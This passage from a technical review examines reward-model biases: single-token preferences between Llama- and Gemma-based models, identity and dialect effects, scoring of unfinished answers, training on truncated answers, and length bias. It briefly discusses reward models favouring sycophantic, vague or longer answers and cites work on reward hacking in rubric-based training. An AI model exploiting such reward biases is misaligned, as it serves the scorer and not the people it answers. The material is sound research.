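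(The paper writes $\beta$ in front of the logarithm, which fits the opposite convention.) This turns any two language models into a reward model, which a researcher can in principle use to rank every token.

In practice, junk tokens dominate the ranking. Take a code fragment to which the first model gives a probability of $10^{-20}$ and the second $10^{-12}$. Neither model would ever write it, but the log-ratio is 18.4. If "Freedom" goes from 5% to 50%, which changes the model's answers completely, the log-ratio is only 2.3. The researchers' solution was to multiply the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. With $p$ and $q$ for the token's probabilities under the first and second model, the mixture-weighted log-ratio is

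$$\mathrm{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

With the weighting, the code fragment scores about $10^{-11}$ and "Freedom" scores 0.63. The weighted scores no longer equal the reward in the formula above, so training Gemma on them would not produce Llama. They rank tokens by how visibly the two models differ.

To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer the positive prompts with ten authority words, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". They then compared the copy with the original on nine held-out prompts. With the chat format used in fine-tuning, the weighted score ranked all ten words in its top ten. Three of the seven alternatives did too, but the plain log-ratio did not. Without that format, the weighted score tied for best with one of those alternatives. The researchers chose the weighted score because swapping the two models only flips its sign.

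In a comparison of the small Gemma and Llama chat models, "Freedom" has the highest score, which makes it the most Llama-like token. "Love" has the second-lowest, just above a marker for bold text. "Freedom" also outscores "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, which range from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grows with model size.

The rest of the top five are "That", "Un", "Cur" and a nearly blank token, with "Har" and "Lib" a little further down. Most of these are the start of a longer word or sentence. "Lib", for example, is presumably the start of "Liberty". A language model's probability for a first token depends on all the answers that might start with it, while a reward model scores the token as the entire answer, so the two measure slightly different things even when the response is one token.

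In a set of controlled training runs, the researchers built reward models on the small Llama and Gemma chat models, using the same data and settings for both. They trained some on Skywork, a public collection of about 77,000 preference pairs, and others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from a different dataset. Every thousand steps, they ran an exhaustive token search. In the Skywork runs, the gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training, and then held steady. The choice of dataset made little difference to the final gap, but more data shrank it, and about 100,000 pairs were enough to mostly close it.

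That figure shouldn't be treated as a general threshold. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with Llama persisted at 106,000 pairs. Two public reward models from another group still show a large Llama–Gemma gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text and may also preserve its biases. The controlled runs also used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training the whole network might erase more of the base model's biases.

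This evidence suggests that the one-word split isn't a quirk of one prompt or one developer, but it doesn't show that the split exists in answers longer than a word. Christian, Thompson and colleagues write that the bias makes downstream language models behave in meaningfully different ways, but their evidence is the list of top-scoring tokens. They didn't train a policy with any of the reward models or score any full answers. The only chat model they trained was the Gemma model with a preference for authority, and they trained it on example answers, without a reward model.

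### Full answers that differ in one attribute

To test a preference on full answers, researchers need pairs that differ in one attribute and as little else as possible. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built such pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. A language model rewrote an answer to add an attribute such as jargon, then rewrote the new version to remove it. The two rewrites formed the pair, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. The attributes were length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user thinks) and vagueness. For each attribute, the researchers made pairs for 100 questions and had three people judge every pair.

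The four reward models are closely related to those in the one-word studies. Two are based on Gemma 2 and two on Llama 3, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and all four were trained on the Skywork data. On the pairs for jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time, usually because the models scored the jargon-heavy or vague response higher and people preferred the other one. On list formatting, the choices differed only about 15% of the time, since people preferred lists too.

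Two of these results loosely resemble the one-word and short-string findings. Reward models give higher scores to full answers that contain lists, and bold markers doubled the score of "LOVE", though lists and bold type are different kinds of formatting. Reward models also give higher scores to vague answers, and single tokens such as "depends" and "subjective" scored well on opposite questions. However, a vague answer in this study makes many general claims about a research question, while those tokens decline to name the best thing in the world.

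Bharadwaj and colleagues offer no results on whether the split between agency and communion reappears in longer answers. None of their five attributes covers it, and they average their main results over the four reward models, which hides any difference between the Gemma-based and Llama-based ones. Their method would suit the question well. A researcher could rewrite advice about a job offer, for example, so that one version stresses independence and the other stresses family, then check whether the Llama-based models score the first higher.

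Bharadwaj and colleagues trace the biases to the preference data, whereas the one-word split starts in pretraining. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one response used list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. The reward models amplified these preferences. On the controlled pairs, the attributes had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Further training on pairs in which the biased answer loses reduced the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. A reward model could well get its formatting preferences from annotators and its value preferences from its base model, in which case success in predicting one kind from single words would be little evidence that the other can be predicted the same way.

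### Identity in full answers

Low scores for words such as "Jews", "homosexual" and "blacks" were the most worrying one-word result, and there is more evidence from full answers on this point. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put a short statement such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." in front of an otherwise unchanged answer. They trained their own reward models, which read both answers at once instead of scoring each separately. They trained some on Reddit threads, with upvotes showing which comments people preferred, and others on Anthropic's dataset of machine-written answers compared for helpfulness and harmlessness.

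A Llama 2 model trained on legal advice from Reddit preferred an answer containing "I am a woman." to the same answer without it 98.8% of the time, and to the same answer with "I am a man." 90% of the time. Adding "I am a woman." to the worse of two answers lowered the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points from a baseline of 79%.

The direction of the preference depended on the training data. Models trained on the Reddit data scored answers higher with "I am a woman." than with "I am a man." and, less consistently, higher with "I am black." than with "I am white." Models trained on Anthropic's data scored answers highest with no statement, and higher with "I am white." than with "I am black." Only the results for Anthropic's data agree with the one-word results. Christian, Kirk and colleagues suggest that group names pick up low scores from rejected unsafe responses. That would fit the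 contrast, since Anthropic's data includes comparisons for harmlessness and the Reddit data does not. It fits less well with the much smaller effect the statements had on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data alone. Stating one's own identity also differs from naming a group as the greatest thing ever, so a match in direction could be a coincidence.

Kumar and colleagues also reach a different conclusion about base models from Christian, Thompson and colleagues. Before preference training, their base models had different preferences. Flan-T5, for example, strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", and Falcon did the reverse. After training on the Reddit data, they all had similar preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues found that differences between base models shrink but often remain. The two findings are compatible if training overwrites the base model's preferences where the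 data has a strong pattern and leaves them unchanged elsewhere. Upvotes on personal advice may well depend on who seems to be writing, while ordinary chatbot comparisons probably carry little information about whether "freedom" is better than "love". No one has tested this explanation, and the two groups measured the base models differently, one by asking which answer was better and the other by using word probabilities.

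*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), which converts existing tests of social bias into pairs of responses, contains a closer parallel to the low scores for group names. Leading open reward models avoid racial and religious stereotypes but prefer gender and occupational ones. The models that avoid stereotypes most strongly even prefer an irrelevant response to a coherent stereotypical one. Similarly, in the one-word test, names of racial and religious groups scored below thousands of irrelevant nouns. A broad penalty on anything near a sensitive topic could explain both results. But different tests of the same bias also gave conflicting results in the study, so the shortness of the response is only one possible cause when a one-word test and a full-answer test give different results.

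Answers to survey questions fall between one-word responses and longer ones, since they are short but complete. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) used reward models to score the options of multiple-choice opinion questions and compared the results with the opinions of demographic groups. The order of the groups, from closest match to furthest, was much the same for every reward model. One-word rankings varied far more between models, perhaps because so many tokens in a vocabulary are not sensible answers to any question.

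### Dialect, and a problem with changing the prompt

Only one study runs a one-word test and a full-answer test on the same reward models. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) compared Standard American English with other dialects, mainly African American Vernacular English. Its one-word test scored single tokens as answers to the question about the greatest thing ever. Each token appeared only in the dialect texts ("wanna", "lil") or only in the standard ones ("Calculate", "regardless"). Across ten reward models, the dialect tokens scored 0.55 points higher on average.

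To test full answers, Elle scored the same correct answer to standard and dialect versions of reasoning problems. This time there was no consistent preference. The answer scored higher with the standard version by 0.43 points on algorithm problems and by a negligible 0.04 on maths, but higher with the dialect version by 0.08 on logic and 0.14 on planning. In one family of reward models, the preference reversed depending on whether the model was built from a base Llama or an instruction-tuned one. Elle concludes that preferences for isolated tokens can differ from preferences for full contexts.

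That conclusion may be right, but the test has two weaknesses. The token lists differ in more than dialect. "Calculate" is a strange answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, and "lil" is strange in a different way. The larger problem is that the full-answer test changes the dialect of the question and keeps the answer the same. Training leaves an arbitrary constant in the reward for each prompt, so the gap between two prompts could change sign from task to task without reflecting any preference between responses.

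An experiment in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) shows how to separate a reward model's general preference for a prompt from its preference for responses written for that prompt. It scores identical responses after switching the demographic group in the prompt, using a reward model built on Qwen. Responses that a language model had written for a prompt about a white person scored 0.331 higher under that prompt than under the version about a black person. Responses written for the black version also scored higher under the white one, by 0.153. Half the sum of these figures, 0.24, is a general bonus for the white prompt. Half the difference, 0.09, is a bonus for pairing a response with the prompt it was written for. The general bonus has no effect on training methods that compare responses only within a prompt, but the pairing bonus does, because it rewards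 a policy for tailoring its answers to the user's group.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) compared paired texts in African American Language and mainstream English. Reward models often gave the African American Language versions lower scores, and they agreed with human preferences about 4 percentage points less often on such texts. The lower scores are the opposite of the one-word result, but that result came from different reward models, so the contradiction is only suggestive.

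### When a word's score should carry over

Razin and colleagues' comparison of ordinary reward models, which they call explicit, with implicit ones helps to explain when a preference for a word should extend to longer text. A response's probability is a product over its tokens, so an implicit reward is a sum:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k}\log\frac{\pi(y_k\mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x, y_{<k})}$$

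Here $y_{<k}$ is the part of the response before token $k$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. In an implicit reward model, the score of "Freedom" is one term in the score of every answer to that prompt that begins with "Freedom". But a 300-token answer has 299 other terms, and an answer that praises freedom in different words doesn't contain that term.

One-word responses make the contrast especially sharp. Razin and colleagues assume that the hidden states stay fixed and that all training responses are one token long. Take a training step on the prompt $x$, with chosen token $y_w$ and rejected token $y_l$. In an implicit model, the score of a token $v$ as the answer to some prompt $\bar x$ then changes in proportion to

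$$\mathbb{1}[v=y_w] - \mathbb{1}[v=y_l] - \pi(y_w\mid\bar x) + \pi(y_l\mid\bar x)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If $v$ never appears in the training data, the first two terms are always zero, and the other two don't depend on $v$. The scores of all unseen tokens therefore rise and fall together. They start out tied, and they stay tied however long the training lasts. An exhaustive token search on such a model would reveal nothing about them. An explicit model in the same situation can rank unseen tokens correctly, provided that the hidden states separate good answers from bad ones.

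The assumptions are strong, so Razin and colleagues also trained both kinds of reward model normally, using six language models of up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives each kind's average accuracy on pairs of full responses.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
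| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit reward models generalize much better than implicit ones when the wording changes but the content stays similar. The ten reward models in the one-word studies are explicit, which makes it more likely that a high score for "freedom" reflects the concept and not just the word. The comparison of Llama's and Gemma's word probabilities uses a log-ratio between two language models, which is an implicit reward. The gap between "Freedom" and "Love" in those scores is therefore weaker evidence about answers that express the same ideas in other words.

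For an explicit model, the condition for carrying over is simple to state. Let $u$ be the weights of the linear head. The model prefers the word "freedom" to "love" when

$$\big\langle u,\; h_{\text{freedom}} - h_{\text{love}} \big\rangle > 0$$

and it prefers an essay on freedom to an essay on love when the same inequality holds for the essays' final hidden states. Moving from word to essay has to change both hidden states in ways that mostly cancel along $u$. When Razin and colleagues checked a similar condition on paraphrases of short statements of agreement and disagreement, it held for every pair with instruction-tuned models and for about 97% with base models. A one-word answer and an essay are much further apart than two paraphrases. They differ in length, formatting and usually in the question that prompted them, and the explicit models that learned from maths did no better than guessing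 on chat and code.

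## Scoring unfinished answers

An unfinished answer resembles a full answer much more than a single word does, because it contains every word up to the cut. Several research groups have measured how well the score of such a prefix predicts the score of the whole answer, mostly to save computing time. A developer who wants the best of a thousand answers could stop generating those whose openings score badly. These groups found that prefix scores track final scores fairly closely, but Nikulkov found that ordinary reward models do little better than chance halfway through a response.

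### Two sets of results

Nikulkov also read the output of his seven standard reward models at the middle token of each held-out response. Their accuracy fell from between 84% and 94% at the last token to between 48% and 60% at the middle one. Their outputs also change sharply from token to token. In the model built on Llama 3.1 8B, the mean squared change between neighbouring tokens is 9.18, so a typical change is about 3 points. A gap that large between the scores of two complete answers would imply a 95% preference for the higher-scoring one. When Nikulkov trained Llama-based reward models on three preference datasets and tested each on all three, midpoint accuracy stayed between 48.9% and 53.8%.

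The studies with the opposite result correlated the scores of prefixes with those of full answers. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.81 between the score of an answer's first 100 tokens and its final score. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.51 after 32 tokens, which rose to 0.97 after 96. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) and *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also report positive correlations, and both use them to generate high-scoring text faster.

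| Study | Reward model | Responses | Where the prefix ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikulkov | Seven, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters | Held-out Skywork preference pairs | Halfway |
| Wang and colleagues | ArmoRM | Five answers by Llama 3 8B to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public dataset | 100 tokens |
| Quamar and colleagues | A DeBERTa model with 0.3 billion parameters | Answers by Llama 3.1 8B to 50 prompts from Anthropic's dataset | Every 32 tokens |
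| Sun and colleagues | Mistral-7B-RM | Answers by Llama 3 8B to 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a test set | 256 tokens in the main example |
| Li and colleagues | A Llama 7B model | Anthropic's dataset | The end of a phrase or thought |

The 0.97 figure is less impressive than it looks because Quamar and colleagues capped answers at 128 tokens. It compares scores after 96 tokens with scores at most 32 tokens later, and many of those "final" scores are probably for unfinished answers too. They also call their scorer a process reward model, but it is an ordinary reward model trained on human preferences, with no labels for individual steps.

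### How much correlation to expect

A part of something usually correlates with the whole, even if the part says nothing about the rest. Let $P$ be the prefix score, $F$ the final score and $R = F - P$ the remainder, meaning whatever the rest of the answer adds. If $R$ is independent of $P$, then

$$\operatorname{corr}(P, F) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k}}, \qquad k = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(R)}{\operatorname{Var}(P)}$$

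A correlation of 0.81 requires $k = 1/0.81^2 - 1 \approx 0.52$, so the variance of the remainder needs to be only about half that of the prefix score. The reward model can reach this correlation without predicting how the answer will continue.

Quamar and colleagues found that the score of an unfinished answer had a correlation of 0.51 with the final score at a quarter of their maximum length, and 0.97 at three quarters. If a scorer added independent points of equal variance for each sentence, these correlations would be 0.50 and 0.87. The correlation they found at three quarters is higher, so the last part of the answer changes the score less than its share of the text would suggest. This fits their finding that the variance among candidate continuations fell by nearly 46% from the first block of 32 tokens to the second, and by over 75% by the fourth.

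These correlations show that a reward model scores the same words similarly with and without the rest of the answer, which Nikulkov's results show isn't guaranteed. They don't show whether a fragment's score predicts the score of a different full answer with the same content, which is what researchers want from one-word tests.

### Why the results differ

The two kinds of study don't measure quite the same thing. Nikulkov checked midpoint scores against the annotators' choices, while the others checked prefix scores against the reward model's own final scores. The difference is too small to explain the conflict. If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of $\rho$ means that prefix and final scores put two answers in the same order with probability

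$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

which is 80% for a correlation of 0.81. Nikulkov's Llama-based model agrees with the annotators on 92.6% of pairs at the last token. If its errors were unrelated to the disagreements between prefix and final scores, its midpoint accuracy would be $0.80 \times 0.926 + 0.20 \times 0.074$, or about 76%. The actual figure is 51%.

Pooling answers to different prompts could account for much more. A preference pair always contains two answers to the same prompt, but Wang and colleagues computed one correlation across all their prompts. Some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the answer, partly because of the arbitrary constant that training leaves in each prompt's scores, and this raises the prefix score and the final score together. Suppose a share $w$ of the variance in both scores lies between prompts. Then

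$$\rho_{\text{pooled}} = w\,\rho_{\text{between}} + (1-w)\,\rho_{\text{within}}$$

If the prompts' average prefix scores correlate perfectly with their average final scores and $w$ is 0.81, the pooled correlation is 0.81 even when prefix scores don't predict which of two answers to the same prompt will score higher. If $w$ is 0.6 instead, the correlation within prompts would have to be about 0.53 to give the same pooled correlation. The paper doesn't report $w$, so the effect of pooling on its figure is unknown.

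Pooling can't be the whole explanation, because Sun and colleagues computed the correlation separately for each of their 100 prompts and still found it positive. In their main example, they sampled 1,000 answers to a question about stealing money from someone's bank account. A refusal that began "Never, ever do this" scored 2.92 as a prefix and 8.19 when complete, the highest final score. An answer that began to explain how hackers work scored −1.88 and then −0.50. Stopping every answer whose prefix scored below 2.92 would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and kept the top-scoring answer, though nobody could have known that threshold in advance. This is an easy case, since the first sentence shows whether the answer is a refusal. Sun and colleagues expect the correlation to vary between prompts.

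The method Sun and colleagues built on this finding provides stronger evidence. It starts far more answers than a GPU has the memory to finish. Whenever memory runs short, it scores the prefixes and drops the lowest-scoring ones, half of them in this test. If prefix scores were noise, the survivors would be a random sample, and the result should be roughly as good as the best of 120 answers, the number one GPU can complete at once. With ArmoRM as the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the method beat the best of 120 in 66% of comparisons, averaged over three generating models. The best of 3,840 complete answers beat it in 63%. Prefix scores therefore help choose between answers to the same prompt, at least for this reward model.

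Short answers also inflate the correlations. If an answer has fewer than 100 tokens, its first 100 tokens are the whole answer, so the two scores are identical. Wang and colleagues note that these answers form a straight line in their plot, but don't say how many there are. If they made up a fifth of the sample, with the same average and spread as the rest, the correlation among the longer answers would be about 0.76 instead of 0.81. The line of short answers also lies below the line that best fits all the data, so longer answers mostly gain points between token 100 and the end. Sun and colleagues' method has the same problem, because it treats an already finished answer's partial and final scores as equal.

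None of this gets close to 51%. The remaining gap is most likely because the studies read the score at different tokens. In the type of language model that most reward models start from, the hidden state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Reading the score halfway through a long answer therefore gives the same number as submitting the first half alone with nothing after it. But software that submits a response usually puts it in a chat format, which adds a marker at the end of the reply. Training used only the output at that marker, so the linear head learned to score only the hidden states found there. It receives roughly that kind of hidden state when the marker follows a half-finished answer, but without the marker it receives the hidden state of a word in mid-sentence.

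This explanation is an inference, and no experiment in these papers tests it directly. Nikulkov doesn't report midpoint accuracy with a closing marker added. Sun and colleagues describe joining the prompt to the partial response and don't mention a marker. Two facts support the explanation. Nikulkov observes that scores often jump at the end-of-sequence token, even in reward models he trained so that scores would change smoothly. The DeBERTa model that Quamar and colleagues used reads text in both directions and takes its score from a fixed position at the start, so cutting the answer doesn't move the scoring position. Scoring Nikulkov's half-answers again with the marker attached would be an easy way to settle the question.

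The place of the cut matters too, and here there is direct evidence. Li and colleagues let the generating language model decide where a segment ends. At each token they compute the entropy of its next-token probabilities,

$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

and when this exceeds a threshold, they end the segment just before that token. The idea is that a language model is fairly sure of its next word within a phrase and much less sure where a new thought begins. Prefixes that ended at these points had a higher correlation with the full answer than prefixes of fixed length, and their scores picked the annotators' choice more often. The entropy itself may not be essential. When the researchers simply cut at full stops, the resulting answers got slightly better ratings from GPT-4 and Claude 3, though generating them took about 55%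 more passes through the language model. Nikulkov's midpoints fall wherever half the tokens have gone by, often in the middle of a sentence, which probably lowers accuracy further.

The responses also differ. Most of the correlations were calculated on several answers from one language model, while Nikulkov used existing preference pairs. This difference could shift the results in either direction, and no study has compared the two kinds of responses on the same reward model.

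### Training a reward model to score prefixes

Nikulkov proposes a remedy called temporally coherent reward modelling, which trains the output at every token to predict the final score. Let $r_k$ be the output at token $k$ and $r_K$ the output at the last token. The method adds two penalties to the usual loss for each response in a pair:

$$0.01 \sum_{k<K} \big(r_k - \bar r_K\big)^2 \;+\; 0.1 \sum_{k<K} \big(r_k - \bar r_{k+1}\big)^2$$

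The bars mark numbers that training treats as fixed targets. Without them, the model could reduce the penalty by moving its final score towards its guesses.

In Nikulkov's tables for the first penalty alone, accuracy on full responses is lower with fixed targets than without them at every weight he tried from 0.1 upwards. At a weight of 1.0, for example, it is 72.8% with them and 83.8% without. At 0.01, fixed targets make little difference. These results contradict his claim that fixed targets slow the loss of accuracy as the penalties grow.

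The first penalty works because the best guess under squared error is the average. Suppose that 70% of the continuations of some prefix end with a score of 4 and the other 30% with a score of −2. For any guess $f$, the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(F - f)^2\big] = \operatorname{Var}(F) + \big(\mathbb{E}[F] - f\big)^2$$

which is smallest when $f$ equals the expected final score, here 2.2. The second penalty pulls each output towards the next one. At its optimum, the output at each token is the expected output at the following token, and working backwards from the end gives the expected final score again. Reinforcement learning uses the same two objectives to train value functions, which estimate the future reward from a given point.

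The table gives accuracy on held-out Skywork pairs.

| Starting model | Last token, standard | Middle token, standard | Middle token, coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 50.4% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 88.9% |

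Coherent training changes accuracy at the last token by at most 0.6 percentage points. The first half of a response therefore contains most of the information needed to predict the annotators' choice in this dataset, and standard reward models do badly at the midpoint because they were not trained to use that information there. Implicit reward models, which add up a term for every token, reach 74% to 80% accuracy at the midpoint without an extra penalty, but they are less accurate on full responses.

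The gain depends on the data. On Anthropic's dataset, a coherent model trained on the same source scores 66.1% at the midpoint of an answer and 72.5% at the end. One trained on UltraFeedback scores only 54.5% and 56.5%, so its midpoint score is low mainly because it does poorly on this dataset even with complete answers.

Nikulkov also checked whether the outputs equal expected final scores. Early in a response, they are too low for chosen responses and too high for rejected ones, but even perfect forecasts would show this pattern when sorted by outcome. A better test is whether the error $F - P$, the final score minus the prefix score, is correlated with $P$. There should be no correlation, but it is positive, so the outputs only approximate expected final scores, with high scores not high enough and low scores not low enough.

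If the outputs were exact, the remainder $R$ would be uncorrelated with $P$, and the squared correlation between prefix and final scores would equal the share of the variance in final scores that the prefix already determines. For a correlation of 0.81, that share would be 66%.

Li and colleagues suggest that ordinary reward models already approximate such a value function when the cut falls at the end of a thought, but they also find that longer prefixes score higher on average. An expected final score can't rise on average as the text grows, because the earlier expectation already takes the later ones into account. Ordinary prefix scores may put prefixes in nearly the right order, but they aren't estimates of the final score.

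### Expected outcome and the quality of the fragment

An expected final score measures how an answer will probably turn out, which can differ from how good the fragment is. Nikulkov acknowledges this, and one of his examples illustrates it. For a question about the capital of Italy, a coherent model based on Qwen3 32B gives its highest final score to "Rome". When the answer continues with "also known as The Eternal City", the score drops as the extra phrase begins and partly recovers once the phrase proves to be true. Nothing in "Rome, also known as" is false, so the drop comes from what might follow.

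The expected score of an unfinished answer also depends on which model finishes it. Wang and colleagues took the opening tokens of answers by a strong language model, Qwen2.5-72B, and had a weaker model write the rest. Openings of fewer than ten tokens were enough to raise the final score significantly above that of answers the weaker model wrote alone. So few words contain hardly any quality to reward, so the benefit must come mostly from steering what the weaker model writes next.

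A model trained to be coherent learns the expected score for the writers in its training data, which might become a problem once a policy starts to change. This caused little trouble in Nikulkov's reinforcement learning runs, where a frozen coherent model replaced the value model that normally keeps learning alongside the policy. The resulting policy earned comparable scores from a different reward model.

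When an answer hits a length limit, the user receives only a fragment. If the fragment has no end marker, a coherent reward model gives it roughly the score the finished answer would have earned. Training on that score would reward the policy for text it never wrote. Some developers avoid this by replacing the score with a flat penalty.

Finding mistakes requires judging the unfinished answer itself. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the earliest wrong step in a worked maths solution, and its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. A coherent Llama 3.1 8B model trained on maths with labels only for final answers averages 44.9. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model trained on step labels, averages 73.5. The two also differ in starting model and data, but part of the gap makes sense in principle, because a solution with a wrong step can still have a good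 chance of reaching the right answer.

### Training on truncated answers

The evidence so far concerns reward models trained on full answers. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) instead trained reward models on truncated answers, cutting both responses in every training pair to a fixed share of their length. All the models started from Google's Gemma 2B and were tested on RewardBench. Three of the four datasets consist largely of machine-written answers, while the fourth, SHP, contains answers and preferences from people.

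| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Reward models trained on only the first half of each answer perform almost as well as those trained on complete answers, and on the RLHFlow data they perform better. The preferences they learn from fragments evidently carry over to complete answers. This agrees with the high midpoint accuracy of Nikulkov's coherent models, since both results indicate that the first half contains most of the information about annotators' choices. The SHP results suggest that this isn't just due to how language models write.

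The totals are stable, but the reward models' accuracy on individual categories changes a lot. When the Skywork answers are cut to 40% of their length, accuracy on ordinary chat falls from 80.7% to 70.4%, while accuracy on reasoning rises from 70.4% to 81.0%. At 33%, reasoning accuracy is back to 70.6%. Qi and colleagues suggest that truncation removes noise, but a benefit that appears at 40% and disappears at 33% looks more like variation between training runs. Length, a simpler cue, also survives truncation, because the researchers keep the same share of each response and the longer response in a pair therefore stays longer.

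Qi and colleagues warn that truncation may improve benchmark results while moving models further from what people value, and they don't recommend it as a route to better alignment. A reward model trained only on the openings of answers hasn't been trained to detect a dangerous mistake at the end of an answer that begins well, and a benchmark with few such answers wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Deleting the question or the solution steps

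In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed different parts of maths problems and their solutions. Their reward models estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For the main tests, they sampled 32 solutions to each question from four benchmarks and used the final-step score from a process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Deleting the question generally changed the scores least. Deleting the second half of the steps often changed them more than deleting the first half did, and deleting everything except the final answer changed them most. Deleting the question also changed the ranking of the solutions least. A complete solution without its question is a strange input, but its score predicts the normal score better than the score of half a solution with its question does.

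A reward model can be right to change its score when part of a solution is removed. If a solution goes wrong in its second half, the first half alone deserves a higher score than the whole. For choosing between solutions, it matters whether the best one still scores highest. Xu and colleagues tested this by using the reward model to pick the best of four solutions from a 7-billion-parameter maths model, which averaged 64.4% across four benchmarks without selection. Selection with the full input raised accuracy to 66.2%. Accuracy was 65.3% without the question, 65.0% without the second half of the steps, and 64.4% without the first half, the same as with no selection. Even the full input added less than two percentage points, so the order of the last three figures could easily be chance.

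Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions on coherence rather than on whether they solve the problem. Deleting the question has a small effect, but this is weak evidence for their conclusion because worked solutions usually repeat the question's important numbers and conditions. A person could often spot an arithmetic error in such a solution without seeing the question.

Two further tests show that the question affects the scores when it is present. Pairing solutions with the wrong questions changed the scores more than removing the questions did. Replacing the numbers in a question with random ones changed the scores even more, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Xu and colleagues take this as more evidence that the models favor consistency. But a solution to the original problem is usually wrong for the altered one, so a reward model that judged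 correctness perfectly would also change its score. To distinguish favoring consistency from judging correctness, a researcher would need solutions that match the question's numbers and read smoothly but rest on faulty reasoning.

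## How length changes the score

Single words, unfinished answers and full answers differ in length as well as content, and reward models often respond to length itself. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting such biases, defines length bias as a preference for longer or shorter responses that is independent of their quality. A bias that adds the same number of points to every answer of a given length can't change the order of single words, but full answers can be ranked differently from single words if the bias depends on content.

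### How a reward model learns to favour longer answers

Annotators choose the longer of two answers slightly more often than the shorter one. Suppose they do so in a share $q$ of pairs, and a reward model can detect only which answer is longer. It can do no better than give the longer answer a fixed bonus $b$. The average loss is then

$$-q \log \sigma(b) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-b)$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(b) = q$, or $b = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, used a version of Anthropic's dataset in which the chosen answer is longer in 58% of test pairs. That share gives a bonus of 0.32 points, which is small.

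Longer answers deserve some of this bonus because they have more room for facts, reasoning and warnings. Zhao and colleagues note that people often rate a thorough explanation above a brief, vague one, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to treat length as a sign of comprehensiveness. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two language models for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios, and both models' scores on a checklist of criteria rose with length.

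Checklists can exaggerate the benefit of length. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), longer answers satisfied more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length had almost no relationship with the criteria that require something to be absent. Each extra claim may also be wrong. An annotator who notices what an answer includes but overlooks its errors would also favour longer answers.

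### The 2023 measurements

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 7B reward models on three datasets. WebGPT has human judgments of long answers to questions, Stack has technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has machine-written dialogue in which one reply comes from a prompt designed to produce worse replies.

| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation between length and score |
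|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

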